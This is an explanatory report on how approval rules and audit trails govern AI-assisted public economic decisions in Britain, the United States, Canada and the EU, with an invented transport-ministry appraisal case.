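# Committee Sign-off and Audit Trails for AI in Public Economic Decisions

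## What sign-off and audit trails are, and where AI enters public economic decisions

Sign-off and audit trails are two controls on decisions that public bodies make with help from artificial intelligence (AI). A sign-off is a recorded approval that an analysis, system or decision must have before it can go forward. The approver is the person or body whose sign-off the rules require. An audit trail is a linked set of records that lets an outsider reconstruct how a public body reached a decision and who took part. Ministries kept approval slips and case files long before they had computers, but approvers now also sign off on work done with AI. Officials use AI to forecast growth and tax revenue, classify spending, summarise proposals, prepare policy papers and, in some agencies, draft regulations. This work feeds into public economic decisions, which are public bodies' decisions on investment,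 spending, grants, regulation, and monetary or fiscal policy.

### The basic terms

A log is a record of events made as they happen, by a machine or a person. For example, a server records that an official ran a forecasting model at 10:14 on Tuesday, and a committee secretary records who attended a meeting on Friday. Logs are part of an audit trail, but the trail also needs records that connect them. If no record connects Tuesday's model run to a paragraph in Friday's briefing, an auditor can't reconstruct the decision from the two logs, even if both are accurate.

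An override is a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. A formality is a control that people carry out but that would not change the outcome even if the proposal were flawed. Formalities are hard to spot because an official who reads a sound proposal closely before signing leaves the same signature as one who never opens it.

System approval is permission to use an AI system, while decision approval is consent to a single decision that the system informed. A finance ministry gives system approval when it clears a revenue-forecasting model for its staff. Its minister gives decision approval when signing a budget that relies on this spring's forecast. The minister probably never saw the model's tests, and the people who cleared it did so without this spring's data. A model that passed its tests can still be badly wrong in a given year, so if a ministry has only system approval,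 nobody reviews the individual decision.

People who call for a sign-off may want it to prevent errors, or they may want somebody to be answerable for errors discovered later. Either aim can easily be met without the other. A minister who signs papers without reading them won't catch any errors in them, but parliament will still know whom to summon. A junior analyst may catch an error without being named in any record.

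### One decision, from data to audit

Most public economic decisions go through similar stages. Someone gathers data, a model or an AI system turns the data into an estimate or a draft, and an analyst turns that into advice. A committee discusses the advice, an accountable official or minister decides, and auditors may review the decision years later.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, provides the broadest overview of what AI does along this path in finance ministries. Its working paper for senior budget officials, *Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Financial Management* (2025), and its chapter *AI in public financial management* cover much of the same ground. Public financial management means budgeting, spending, accounting for and reporting on public money. Both texts draw on individual cases and meetings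 with officials, so they show what some ministries do but not how many do it. The OECD describes the evidence on results as often anecdotal.

At the data stage, AI mostly sorts information. Brazil's National Treasury has to classify the spending of subnational governments by function under an international standard, which used to take 1,000 hours of human work. A machine-learning model, which learns its rules from examples, now does it in 8 hours with over 97% accuracy, according to the OECD. Up to three items in a hundred are still misclassified, in tables that later readers will take as fact. South Korea's dBrain+ works on a larger scale. It draws on 63 systems at 46 institutions, including the tax service and the central bank, and its AI modules scan the data for fiscal risks. Few people would think of asking a minister to sign off a data classification, even though the later stages depend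 on it.

At the model stage, the Czech National Bank has since 2023 compared its economists' estimates of current-quarter growth with those of a machine-learning model. The model is a random forest, which combines 1,000 simple forecasting models that each use a random part of the data. The economists and the random forest used the same data on the same day. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), an article on a speech by the bank's governor, the economists missed by an average of 0.21 percentage points and the random forest by 0.22. The economists could use all the bank's models and added their own judgement, while the random forest ran without either.

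The governor said in the speech that "the judge remains human", but expected the machine to pull ahead soon. If the only purpose of human sign-off were to make a forecast more accurate, a gap of a hundredth of a percentage point would be a weak reason to keep it. The case for the human judge then has to rest on unusual quarters, when the gap may differ from the average, or on accountability, because parliament can question a governor, but not a random forest, about a bad forecast.

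The most accurate forecasting models tend to be black boxes, whose assumptions and calculations nobody can fully follow. The OECD considers them a step back for fiscal transparency even where they improve accuracy. A ministry can log every run of such a model in its audit trail and still be unable to tell a parliamentary committee why the forecast changed. Forecasters are working on the problem. Sweden's National Financial Management Authority built a tool for forecasting gross domestic product (GDP) that shows the effect of each variable over time. In a Czech National Bank working paper on inflation, Blaha (2026) used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that divides a forecast among its inputs according to how much each contributes.

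Newer tools take over more of the economist's own work. *MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026) introduced a research companion for central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements. It consists of plain-text workflow files, a verified dictionary of standard model specifications and a tested reference library. An off-the-shelf coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks in many steps, reads these files and does the econometrics. The plain-text instructions help an audit trail because outsiders can read what the agent was told to do, but only a log of the run can show whether it did so.

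The next stage is the analyst's advice, where language models are now in common use. *Treasury* (Rigby, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, says the British finance ministry does not use AI to draft legislation. Its officials use Copilot and an in-house tool called HMT-GPT, alongside other evidence, when they produce policy drafts. In France, the finance ministry faced 5,400 amendments at the National Assembly's first reading of the 2024 budget. According to the OECD, a language model summarised 94% of them in ten minutes, with an error rate of 5 to 10%. If that rate counts faulty summaries, officials received roughly 250 to 500 of them. The 300 or so amendments without a summary were easy to notice, but faulty summaries may not have been. Some organisations put an assurer, who is independent of the analyst, between analyst and approver to check the analysis and report its state.

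Committees mostly encounter AI in the papers prepared for them. Staff at the European Central Bank (ECB) have used a machine-learning model since the end of 2022 to help prepare monetary policy decisions. Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026) explain in *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* that the model uses 60 economic variables to produce a range within which inflation is likely to fall. Staff compare this range with the official projection. If the projection is near the bottom of the range or below it, they treat this as an upside risk, meaning that inflation may well be higher than projected. In the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the range for core inflation was mostly or entirely above the projection, and inflation turned out 0.2 percentage points higher than projected.

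Four quarters are weak evidence of the model's skill, and two of the four ECB economists who wrote the account had helped develop it. The account still shows where AI enters the process. The ECB's Governing Council makes the decision, and a model helps determine which risks staff present to it. The same holds for a multi-stakeholder committee, an approving or advising body whose members come from different functions, interests or outside groups. Its members may bring more points of view, but they start from the same staff papers.

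An official or a minister still makes the decision itself nearly everywhere. The OECD distinguishes AI that automates tasks and AI that forecasts from "prescriptive" AI, which would propose a course of action, such as how to divide a budget. Finance ministries have mainly used AI for automation and forecasting. They have hesitated even to let it produce fiscal reports, perhaps partly because it is unclear who would then answer to auditors and legislators. That caution may not last. *От тестов к практике* (Голубничая, 2026), published by the Russian outlet ABN 24, reports that Russia's finance ministry already uses AI to consider spending requests and plans to integrate it fully by the next budget cycle. How close this comes to prescription depends on whether the AI sorts the requests or ranks them.

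Auditors review decisions last, sometimes years later. The OECD found that national audit offices and independent fiscal institutions are only beginning to adapt their methods to AI. AI can also help review past decisions. *Narratives under the microscope* (Gorduza, Silva Paranhos and Yotzov, 2026) used language models to extract members' views on growth and inflation from transcripts of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee from 2015 to 2017, and linked these views to votes. Views on growth and on inflation both predicted votes for higher rates, while only views on growth explained votes to cut. The study was possible because the Bank kept transcripts and eventually published them. But transcripts cover only the meeting itself, so they can't show which risks were dropped from the committee's papers beforehand.

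### Why AI that only advises still matters

A person makes the decision in nearly all of these examples, but Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, argues that the AI still needs more supervision than a spreadsheet. The more a system influences which trends, scenarios and risks an institution treats as relevant, the more it shapes the reasoning that follows, whoever holds the formal authority. It can therefore be hard to find out who exercised judgement on the point that mattered, even when formal responsibility is clear.

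France's system for spotting municipalities in financial trouble shows how this can happen without anybody giving up authority. In a 2022 experiment described by the OECD, the tax agency ran a predictive model over 2,500 municipalities and it flagged around 40% of them, or about 1,000. The agency's older algorithm had missed about 17% of those, so roughly 170 municipalities came to official attention because the model changed. Officials can override the model if they decide it was wrong to flag a municipality. But when the model misses a municipality in trouble, officials get no warning that they could override, and there is no file for anyone to sign.

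Mustacchi concludes that accountability has to begin well before the final decision. Where AI plays a material role, the institution should be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they identified, whether anyone questioned or overrode the result, and who took responsibility for using it. This is a sensible but demanding specification for an audit trail. Central banks have always relied on models, and keeping a signed history of every regression would overwhelm their staff. Mustacchi limits the requirement to material uses, so an algorithm that classifies data points matters less than one that generates forecasts or recommendations. Brazil's spending tables suggest that this line is not always easy to draw in advance, since a classification can become the basis of a recommendation two stages later.

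### A transport ministry with 100 appraisals

An invented case makes it easier to compare controls. A transport ministry receives 100 appraisals of road, bridge and rail projects that analysts drafted with AI. An appraisal sets out the costs, benefits and trade-offs of different ways to reach a policy goal. In Britain, HM Treasury's *The Green Book and accompanying guidance* explains how to do this and how to develop a project's business case. Of the 100 appraisals, 80 are sound and 20 contain a serious flaw, meaning one that would lead the ministry to refuse or rework the project if it knew. For example, a draft might count the same travel-time savings twice or use a traffic forecast for the wrong road. The ministry does not know how many appraisals are flawed, or which ones. These numbers keep the arithmetic simple and are not an estimate of how often AI drafts go wrong.

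Suppose a committee must sign each of 100 appraisals before the money goes out, and 20 of the projects are flawed. If the committee would sign the appraisals whatever they contained, the sign-off is a formality. The flawed projects get funding, and an auditor later finds 100 signatures in good order. System approval would not have helped much, because the ministry may have cleared the AI drafting tool a year earlier on the grounds that most of its test drafts were sound, as most of these are. An audit trail can stop a flawed project only if somebody reads it in time. If a bridge later turns out to be a waste of money, an auditor can use the trail to trace double-counted savings to the AI draft and identify the analyst who passed them on and the people who signed.

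Some flaws are omissions, which checking the figures won't reveal. A draft may compare a bypass with a wider road, get every sum right, and leave out a bus lane that would have met the same need for a tenth of the price. The committee can check each figure and approve the bypass without learning that the bus lane was an option.

No single kind of evidence can show how many of the 20 a given arrangement would stop and whether anyone could trace the rest. Written rules show who must approve a decision and what records they must keep, but not whether anyone reads before signing. Theory and legal argument can show what should follow when a ministry adds approvers or moves authority, but only under assumptions that a real office may not meet. In experiments, researchers can plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch, but those reviewers seldom have a minister waiting for the answer. The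 court record on the termination of US humanities grants shows one real decision in detail. Inquiries and audits do the same for other decisions, mostly because somebody already suspected that something had gone wrong. Approval and override statistics also cover large numbers of ordinary cases, but they do not show which proposals were flawed.

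## How written rules assign approval

Britain, the United States and Canada all have written rules on who must approve analysis or AI in government, but what is approved differs. In Britain, an approver signs off a piece of analysis. In the United States, an official accepts the risk of using AI for a particular purpose. In Canada, a senior official or a cabinet committee permits an automated system to operate. If a transport ministry used AI to draft 100 appraisals, somebody would check every one under the British guidance. If the ministry only had to approve the drafting tool, nobody would have to read any of them.

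### Britain: sign-off on the analysis

*The AQuA Book* (2025) is the British government's guidance on the quality of its analysis. It is by the Government Analysis Function, which brings together the government's economists, statisticians and other analysts. The previous edition, from 2015, followed a review of the models that ministries relied on. In the book, "shall" marks a requirement that applies in all circumstances, while "should" marks a recommendation, and a department that doesn't follow it must explain why.

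The book defines four roles. The commissioner asks for the analysis and accepts it as fit for purpose. The analyst designs the work, carries it out and does the first checks. The assurer reviews those checks, adds others where necessary, and confirms to the approver that the analyst scoped, executed and documented the work properly. The approver scrutinises the analyst's and assurer's work and confirms that the assurance was adequate. A committee can fill any of these roles, but one individual, such as its chair, is accountable overall for the role.

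In the transport ministry, the director of the roads programme might commission an appraisal, an economist might draft it with AI, a colleague from another team might assure it, and the chief economist might approve it. The book requires only one separation among these four people, which keeps the check on the figures independent. The analyst and the assurer "shall be separate from one another in all cases", but on quick or simple work one person may combine other roles. The programme director could therefore both commission and approve the appraisal of a bypass.

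The approver has fewer mandatory duties than the word "approver" suggests. The approver "shall" review the assurance evidence and be confident that the analysis is of sufficient quality, but only "should" give the analysts "sufficient challenge". Someone who reads a reassuring statement from the assurer and signs has arguably met the mandatory duties without reading the appraisal. In an early draft of the chapter on sign-off, the Government Analysis Function's *Delivery, communication and sign-off*, the assurer "shall" report the state of the checks to the approver. The draft had no official status, and the final text changed "shall" to "should". Both versions allow the report to go through the analyst, so an approver may learn how well the checks went from the person whose work was checked.

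The ministry checks each analysis in proportion to its risk. It considers how likely an error is and how much damage it would do, along with factors such as the novelty of the method and how heavily the decision relies on the analysis. This sensibly avoids months of checks on a minor estimate, but it works less well for errors that a tool repeats. Suppose the ministry rates each of its smaller road schemes as low risk and reviews each one quickly. If the AI tool double-counts travel-time savings in the same way every time, the damage adds up across schemes that each looked minor. The AQuA Book notes that analysis used for many purposes may need more assurance than any single decision suggests, but the ministry would have to recognise that this applies to its drafting tool.

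The rules are even less strict when time is short. If there was too little time for proper assurance, the department should say so in a statement that sets out the known limitations. For urgent analysis, where the need outweighs the risk of poor quality, departments can skip some of the steps and follow separate guidance. Much budget work is urgent, including the French budget amendments that a language model summarised.

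The second edition treats AI as a black box model. With such models, the design of the analysis and checks of the outputs by subject experts matter more. At the end, the Government Analysis Function makes the approver responsible for confirming that the department has dealt with every risk and ethical concern the model raises. This may involve an ethics committee, regular reviews, and reports to the commissioner on the model's "health", such as whether changes in the data have made it less accurate.

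Approving a model's output is a heavy responsibility to place on somebody who, by definition, cannot see how the model reached its answer. Most of the book's advice on AI suits a predictive model better than a drafting tool. An analyst can hold back part of the traffic data and test a forecasting model on it. For generative AI, the book suggests comparing outputs with a known right answer, but an appraisal of a new bypass has no such answer to show that it left out a bus lane. An expert who knows the town might think of the bus lane, which is probably why the book relies so heavily on expert review.

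According to the Government Analysis Function, a third party may also act as analyst, assurer and approver at every stage, but the commissioning department remains accountable for meeting the book's requirements. For example, a consultancy could draft appraisals with its own AI, have another of its teams check them and then approve them itself, and the ministry would still have to answer for the result.

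### The United States: accepting the risk of a use

A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, governs how American federal agencies use AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), issued in 2025, replaced a Biden administration memo but kept much of its structure. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, at least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024. The Federation of American Scientists describes the newer memo as a more flexible, agency-driven model.

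Every agency must have a chief AI officer, who has the conflicting jobs of promoting the adoption of AI and overseeing compliance with the rules on its risks. The same officer can waive one or more of those rules for a particular system, after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. These requirements constrain the officer, but someone whose job includes promoting AI may notice impediments more readily than risks.

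Large agencies must also have an AI governance board, a multi-stakeholder committee with members from offices such as budget, statistics, legal counsel, privacy and civil rights. The deputy secretary or an equivalent chairs the board, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. OMB asks the board to "coordinate and govern" AI issues but does not require it to vote on individual systems. Accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" have the power to accept the risk of a particular use, although an agency could give its board a veto.

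The stricter controls apply only to high-impact AI, whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before deployment and write an impact assessment. An agency reviewer who took no part in the development comments on the assessment. The agency must show these comments to the official who accepts the risk, and that official signs. This resembles the British arrangement, in which the checker is independent but the approver need not be. However, the American official signs for a system and its intended use, which makes this a system approval. High-impact uses also need "suitable" human oversight, but no clause requires a signature on each decision.

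OMB lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including decisions on federal benefits and hiring. An agency official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing why a use does not meet the definition, but the chief AI officer may reverse that conclusion at any time. Whether a use meets the definition depends largely on what the term "principal basis" means. OMB says a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight".

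In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, offered a narrower reading for federal hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports OPM's reasoning that AI output "generally does not serve as a principal basis" for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI-assisted work. OPM added that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a use, because the official's review and adoption must "supply the decision's own justification".

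OPM wanted to help agencies that it thought were treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Its argument is reasonable if officials review the work independently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can strongly influence the outcome by assessing, summarising and recommending candidates, yet escape the minimum safeguards. He also told FedScoop that agencies had often concluded that a tool was not high-impact if it didn't directly make the decision.

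On OPM's reading, an official's sign-off can take a system out of the high-impact category, so the agency no longer has to test it before use, assess its impact or monitor it. But those measures would help show whether the official's review is independent in practice. If the sign-off is a formality, the agency has neither a real review nor the required safeguards, and its paperwork will look the same as that of an agency with diligent reviewers.

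The other notable addition to the American rules, a December 2025 memo, covers the output of language models. GovExec (2025) reports that OMB told agencies to use models that prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty, and to give staff a way to report models that fall short. Vendors must supply documents on training, risks and test scores, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, and the memo lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. These documents may help an approver, but neither outlet describes any new approver or sign-off.

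### Canada: an approver to match the risk

Canada ties the seniority of the approver to a system's impact score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. In the 2023 version of the directive, systems at levels I and II needed no special approval. A level III system needed approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior official, and a level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet. A human also had to make the final decision at levels III and IV, while systems at levels I and II could decide without direct human involvement.

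A consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), later proposed closing the gap at the lowest levels by having an assistant deputy minister approve systems at levels I and II. Departments would also document human overrides and use them to find problems. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to "strengthen senior-level accountability", according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

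A one-point difference on a questionnaire can change who must approve a system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 75. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for these measures may deduct 15% from its risk score. Suppose a system has a risk score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at level III. If the department also has 60 of the 75 points for risk reduction, exactly 80%, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to level II. With 59 points, the system would have stayed at level III, and the 2023 rules would have required the deputy head to approve it and a human to make the final decision.

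Some of the points for risk reduction come from questions about procedural fairness, which include questions about audit trails. A department that keeps better records can therefore end up needing a less senior approver, or none under the 2023 rules. This may be worthwhile if somebody uses the records to find errors, but an audit trail that nobody reads gets the same points. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one. This is cautious for questions about protective measures but not for questions about risk, where a department that knows less about its system may report less risk.

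Outside experts provide a limited check. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, peer review starts at level II, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use. Reviewers can be academics, government experts or researchers from non-governmental organisations, but also contracted vendors. They have no veto, but publication gives critical reviewers some influence because opponents of the system can read their criticism.

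### Central banks, public investors and commercial banks

These government-wide rules cover some central banks and public investors but not others. M-25-21 applies to government corporations and independent regulatory agencies. The statute it refers to lists the Federal Reserve Board as one of these agencies, so the Board must have a chief AI officer. It does not have to convene a governance board, because only 24 large agencies, such as the Treasury and the Department of Transportation, must do so. Canada's directive applies to departments, so it does not cover the Bank of Canada or the Canada Infrastructure Bank, which invests public money. Both are Crown corporations, which the 2023 text allowed to opt in by agreement.

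In 2025 the Bank for International Settlements published *Governance of AI adoption in central banks*, in which risk managers from central banks in the Americas recommended that central banks set up an interdisciplinary AI committee, adopt principles for responsible use and keep an inventory of AI tools. The recommendations are not binding, and a committee that sets policy for AI tools may never see the forecast that goes to the officials who set interest rates.

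Commercial banks have had detailed guidance on models since 2011, and American regulators replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover forecasts by the Federal Reserve or any ministry, but its description of a good check goes further than most government rules. It calls for "effective challenge" by people who have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and "the organizational standing and influence to effect any change". British rules require a ministry's assurer to be independent, but not to have any influence.

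Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. In urgent cases they may use it earlier, preferably with limits on its use or closer monitoring. The regulators care more about how rigorous a validation is than about which part of the organisation the validators work in. This test of independence is looser than Britain's fixed separation, but it may be better, since an assurer from another team can still approve work without checking it properly.

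In a footnote, the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, such as coding agents, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must rely on their general risk management for these. The guidance covers models like the Czech National Bank's random forest, but not the coding agent that runs the Bank for International Settlements' research workflows or a chatbot that drafts policy papers. Even for the models it covers, the Federal Reserve sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow the guidance. The regulators can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law.

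### Independence and refusal

The table compares the rules on the four points that determine how much effect an approval has. The Canadian column uses the 2023 version of the directive.

| | Britain | United States | Canada | US banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The approver, often a senior analyst | The official who accepts the risk | Deputy head at level III, Treasury Board at level IV | Each bank decides |
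| Trigger | Any analysis, with more checks for higher risk | AI output that is a "principal basis" for a decision affecting rights or safety | A system that makes or supports a decision about a client | Use of a quantitative model, with more checks for material ones |
| Independence | Assurer independent of analyst | Reviewer from outside the development team | Peer reviewers from level II upwards | Challengers with "sufficient independence" |
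| Refusal or non-compliance | Analyst revises the work | Agency stops using the AI unless it has a waiver | System may not start without the required approval | No enforceable consequence |

All of these rules require the person who checks the work to be independent, but none requires the approver to be independent of the people who want the project. An approver from inside the programme has the advantage of knowing it well and being able to change it. But a roads director who has promised a local mayor a bypass is a poor judge of a draft that recommends one, even if a colleague has checked the sums carefully.

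Written rules cover refusal in less detail than approval. When a British approver rejects an analysis, it goes back to the analyst for revision. The AQuA Book advises departments not to tolerate a high risk of error, but says that if they must, the commissioner should fully understand the risk. It sets out no procedure for a commissioner who wants to use the analysis without approval. This is a serious omission in a ministry, where the commissioner may outrank the approver.

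The American rule is blunter and requires agencies to safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply with the minimum practices. Agencies had a year from April 2025 to document that they complied. However, the obligation applies only to missing steps, so an official can read an independent reviewer's serious concerns about a system, sign anyway and remain in compliance. Small pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them. The public cannot enforce the memo, because OMB specifies in a footnote that it creates no rights or obligations for them.

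Under Canada's directive, a system that requires approval can't lawfully start operating without it. A department can ask a government-wide review board for an exception once its own senior officials have agreed. If a department breaks the rules, the directive allows any measure under the Financial Administration Act that the Treasury Board considers appropriate. This open-ended power could have a large effect or none, depending on how willing the Board is to use it.

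### Do the rules reach an investment programme?

Under Britain's AQuA Book, each of the transport ministry's 100 appraisals needs an assurer who did not draft it, whether or not the analyst used AI. The AQuA Book is for "anyone who commissions, uses, conducts, or assures analysis", and its chapter on proportionality opens with the rule that "All analysis shall be assured."

Canada's directive almost certainly does not cover the programme. It applies to systems "used to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client". An administrative decision is one that affects legal rights, privileges or interests, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that clients are individuals or businesses. Even a summary that AI prepares for the officer deciding on a client's application is in scope. Out-of-scope activities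 include "research, program evaluation, brainstorming and drafting documents" that do not affect anyone's rights or interests. The guide invites departments to consider complying voluntarily for systems "supporting policy decisions".

The test does not directly depend on the size of the public expenditure, so the results can look odd. The directive applies if AI summarises a haulage firm's application for a small grant, but not if AI drafts the case for a billion-dollar bridge.

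The American memo leaves more room for argument. Its definition of high-impact AI includes effects on "critical infrastructure or public safety" and on "strategic assets or resources, including high-value property". A lawyer could plausibly argue that a decision to fund a bridge has a material effect on critical infrastructure. But the memo's list of presumed high-impact uses suggests a narrower reading. It includes the "design, construction, or testing" of public infrastructure that would pose a significant safety risk if it failed. The list therefore covers AI used to calculate how much weight a bridge can bear, but not AI used to estimate whether enough people will drive over it.

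OMB also summarises the test as whether a use of AI has significant effects on "rights or safety", but double-counted travel-time savings mostly waste money. If the ministry adopted OPM's reasoning on hiring, it could also argue that the committee's review supplies the justification for each project. On balance, an American transport department could probably treat its drafting tool as an ordinary use of AI. It would still have to list the tool in its public inventory of AI uses, but nobody would have to sign a risk acceptance for it under the high-impact rules.

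The European Union's AI Act imposes its main duties, including human oversight and logging, on systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses covers areas such as education, employment, policing, migration and essential services. The entry relevant to public spending covers systems that "evaluate the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance benefits and services". The entry on critical infrastructure covers AI used as "safety components" in running it, including for road traffic. A system that controls traffic lights could therefore be high-risk, but one that drafts the appraisal of a new road is not on the list. The European Commission can add uses only within the areas already listed. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", unless it profiles people. Like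 the American "principal basis" test, this exemption depends on somebody's judgement of how much the humans contributed.

Apart from the British guidance, these rules mainly concern decisions about identifiable people and businesses, or threats to safety. It makes sense to start there, because someone wrongly refused a benefit suffers a concentrated loss, and administrative law already gives that person a claim to reasons and a hearing. The cost of a useless bridge is spread over millions of taxpayers, so none of them has much reason to complain. Fewer people outside the ministry will therefore look for the error, which is an argument for stronger checks inside it.

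Budget laws, spending approvals and appraisal manuals such as the Green Book still govern ministries' investment decisions despite the gap in the AI rules. These controls apply whether a person or an AI drafted the case for a project, but they don't cover the questions that AI raises, such as whether one tool has repeated the same mistake in 20 appraisals.

### Whether anyone follows the rules

Canadian departments have had to comply with the directive since April 2020, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* set a goal to "increase and verify" their compliance. It recommended that the responsible assistant deputy minister sign a report confirming that the department complied. The Secretariat would then know whom to ask about a breach, but signing the report can be as much of a formality as giving the original approval.

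British departments have somewhat more direct ways to find out. A small team at HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, independently reviews analysis from across the department, including a sample of its most important models. The AQuA Book also describes how the Department for Education made an error in its 2024–25 allocations under the national school funding formula. The department's own quality assurance had not detected the error, although the first edition of the book had been in circulation for years. An independent review later praised the department's team for being open about the mistake.

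## What an audit trail must record, and what it can reconstruct

A department that discovers an error, as the Department for Education did in its school funding figures, has to find out where it came from and why nobody noticed it sooner. Analysts can often remember why they chose a figure, but a language model's explanation a year later is not reliable. When AI did part of the work, the investigation therefore depends on what people saved at the time.

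### What existing rules ask for

The Government Analysis Function's AQuA Book recommends three logs. An assumptions log records each assumption, its estimated effect and reliability, the date, the reason, who made it and who signed it off. A decisions log covers choices, such as preferring one traffic forecast to another, and records who made them, when and why. A data log lists the data, with a risk assessment and a sign-off. Analysts should also keep a history of changes, and the approver should leave evidence of the approval, such as the notes of the board meeting that granted it.

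These logs suit human analysts. An economist who assumes that traffic will grow by 1% a year knows it is an assumption and can log it. An AI tool may build the same assumption into a draft without anyone choosing it, and the economist can log it only after reading closely enough to notice it. The book's lists of what to log also omit prompts and reviewers' disagreements.

European law concentrates on what the machine records. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system operates. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

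According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use a high-risk system must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, sets the same minimum for the companies that provide the systems. Six months is very short for public investment. A bypass may not open until five years after it is approved, and auditors may not examine the decision until traffic turns out lower than expected.

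None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the EU AI Act's high-risk list (*Annex III*) and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The transport ministry's drafting tool is not on the high-risk list, so these dates don't affect it.

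*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), a research paper, comes closer to what the ministry needs. It proposes a chronological, tamper-evident trail that links technical details, such as data versions and test results, to who owns, approves or waives what.

### One complete record

Suppose one of the ministry's 100 appraisals is for a bypass around a town called Eastmere. The table gives a full record of the appraisal and, for each entry, what an investigator could not establish without it.

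| Field | Entry | Unanswerable without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Traffic counts, version 4; construction cost of £40m, version 2 | Did the error come from the data or from the draft? |
| Model and settings | Supplier's model, release of 12 January; default settings; web search off | Which other appraisals came from the same model? |
| Prompt | "Compare a bypass with widening the existing road", with both data files; three runs, all saved | Did the AI leave out a bus lane, or did the economist ask only about roads? |
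| Full output | 14-page draft of 3 March: £30m in travel time, £12m in fewer accidents, £30m in local productivity | Did the AI or the economist introduce the error? |
| Changes and reasons | J. Hall, economist, cut the accident savings to £10m because of newer police figures | Did anyone work on the draft, and on which parts? |
| Independent check | R. Lind, assurer, 9 March: checked the sums and data files, but not whether benefits overlap | Did the assurer miss the error or never look for it? |
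| What the committee saw | Two-page summary with the cost, three benefit totals and a benefit-cost ratio of 1.75 | Could the members have found the error? |
| Dissent | Finance member asked whether productivity overlapped with travel time; chair relied on the assurer's check | Did anyone warn the committee? |
| Decision | Approved 16 March because the ratio exceeded 1.5; A. Moreau, chair, accountable | Whom should parliament question? |

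The bypass is a mistake even though the record is complete. The £30m in local productivity counts the same travel time again, so the real benefits are £40m and the ratio is 1.0. But an investigator can use the record to trace the error from the AI draft past an economist who was working on another line, an assurer who checked something else and a chair who thought the assurer had checked it. The ministry could then tell assurers to look for overlapping benefits.

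If the ministry kept only the final appraisal and signed minutes that record no discussion, Hall would probably get the blame for a passage the AI wrote, because Hall's name is on the appraisal. The committee would appear to have approved the appraisal unanimously and without concerns. Most seriously, nobody would have a reason to check whether the tool made the same error in the other 99 appraisals.

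The bus lane is harder to trace because it appears nowhere in the record. A decisions log would include it if somebody had considered and rejected it, but nobody did. The only clue is the prompt, which asked about two roads. This is a good reason to show prompts to reviewers before the decision, as Ascher (2026) recommends in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*. Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, is mainly concerned that models tend to go along with whatever a prompt presupposes. A committee member who saw this prompt might have asked why it mentioned only roads.

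### Why an auditor cannot simply run it again

An auditor can check an ordinary spreadsheet by entering the old data and seeing whether it produces the old answer. This method often fails with a language model, even if the ministry kept the exact prompt.

The ministry usually rents the model, which runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier may update or withdraw it. An auditor who sends the Eastmere prompt in 2029 may get an answer from a model that did not exist when the committee met. The version number in the record identifies the old model but does not let the auditor run it. A ministry can avoid this by using a model it can download and store, but it must then keep suitable software and hardware working for years.

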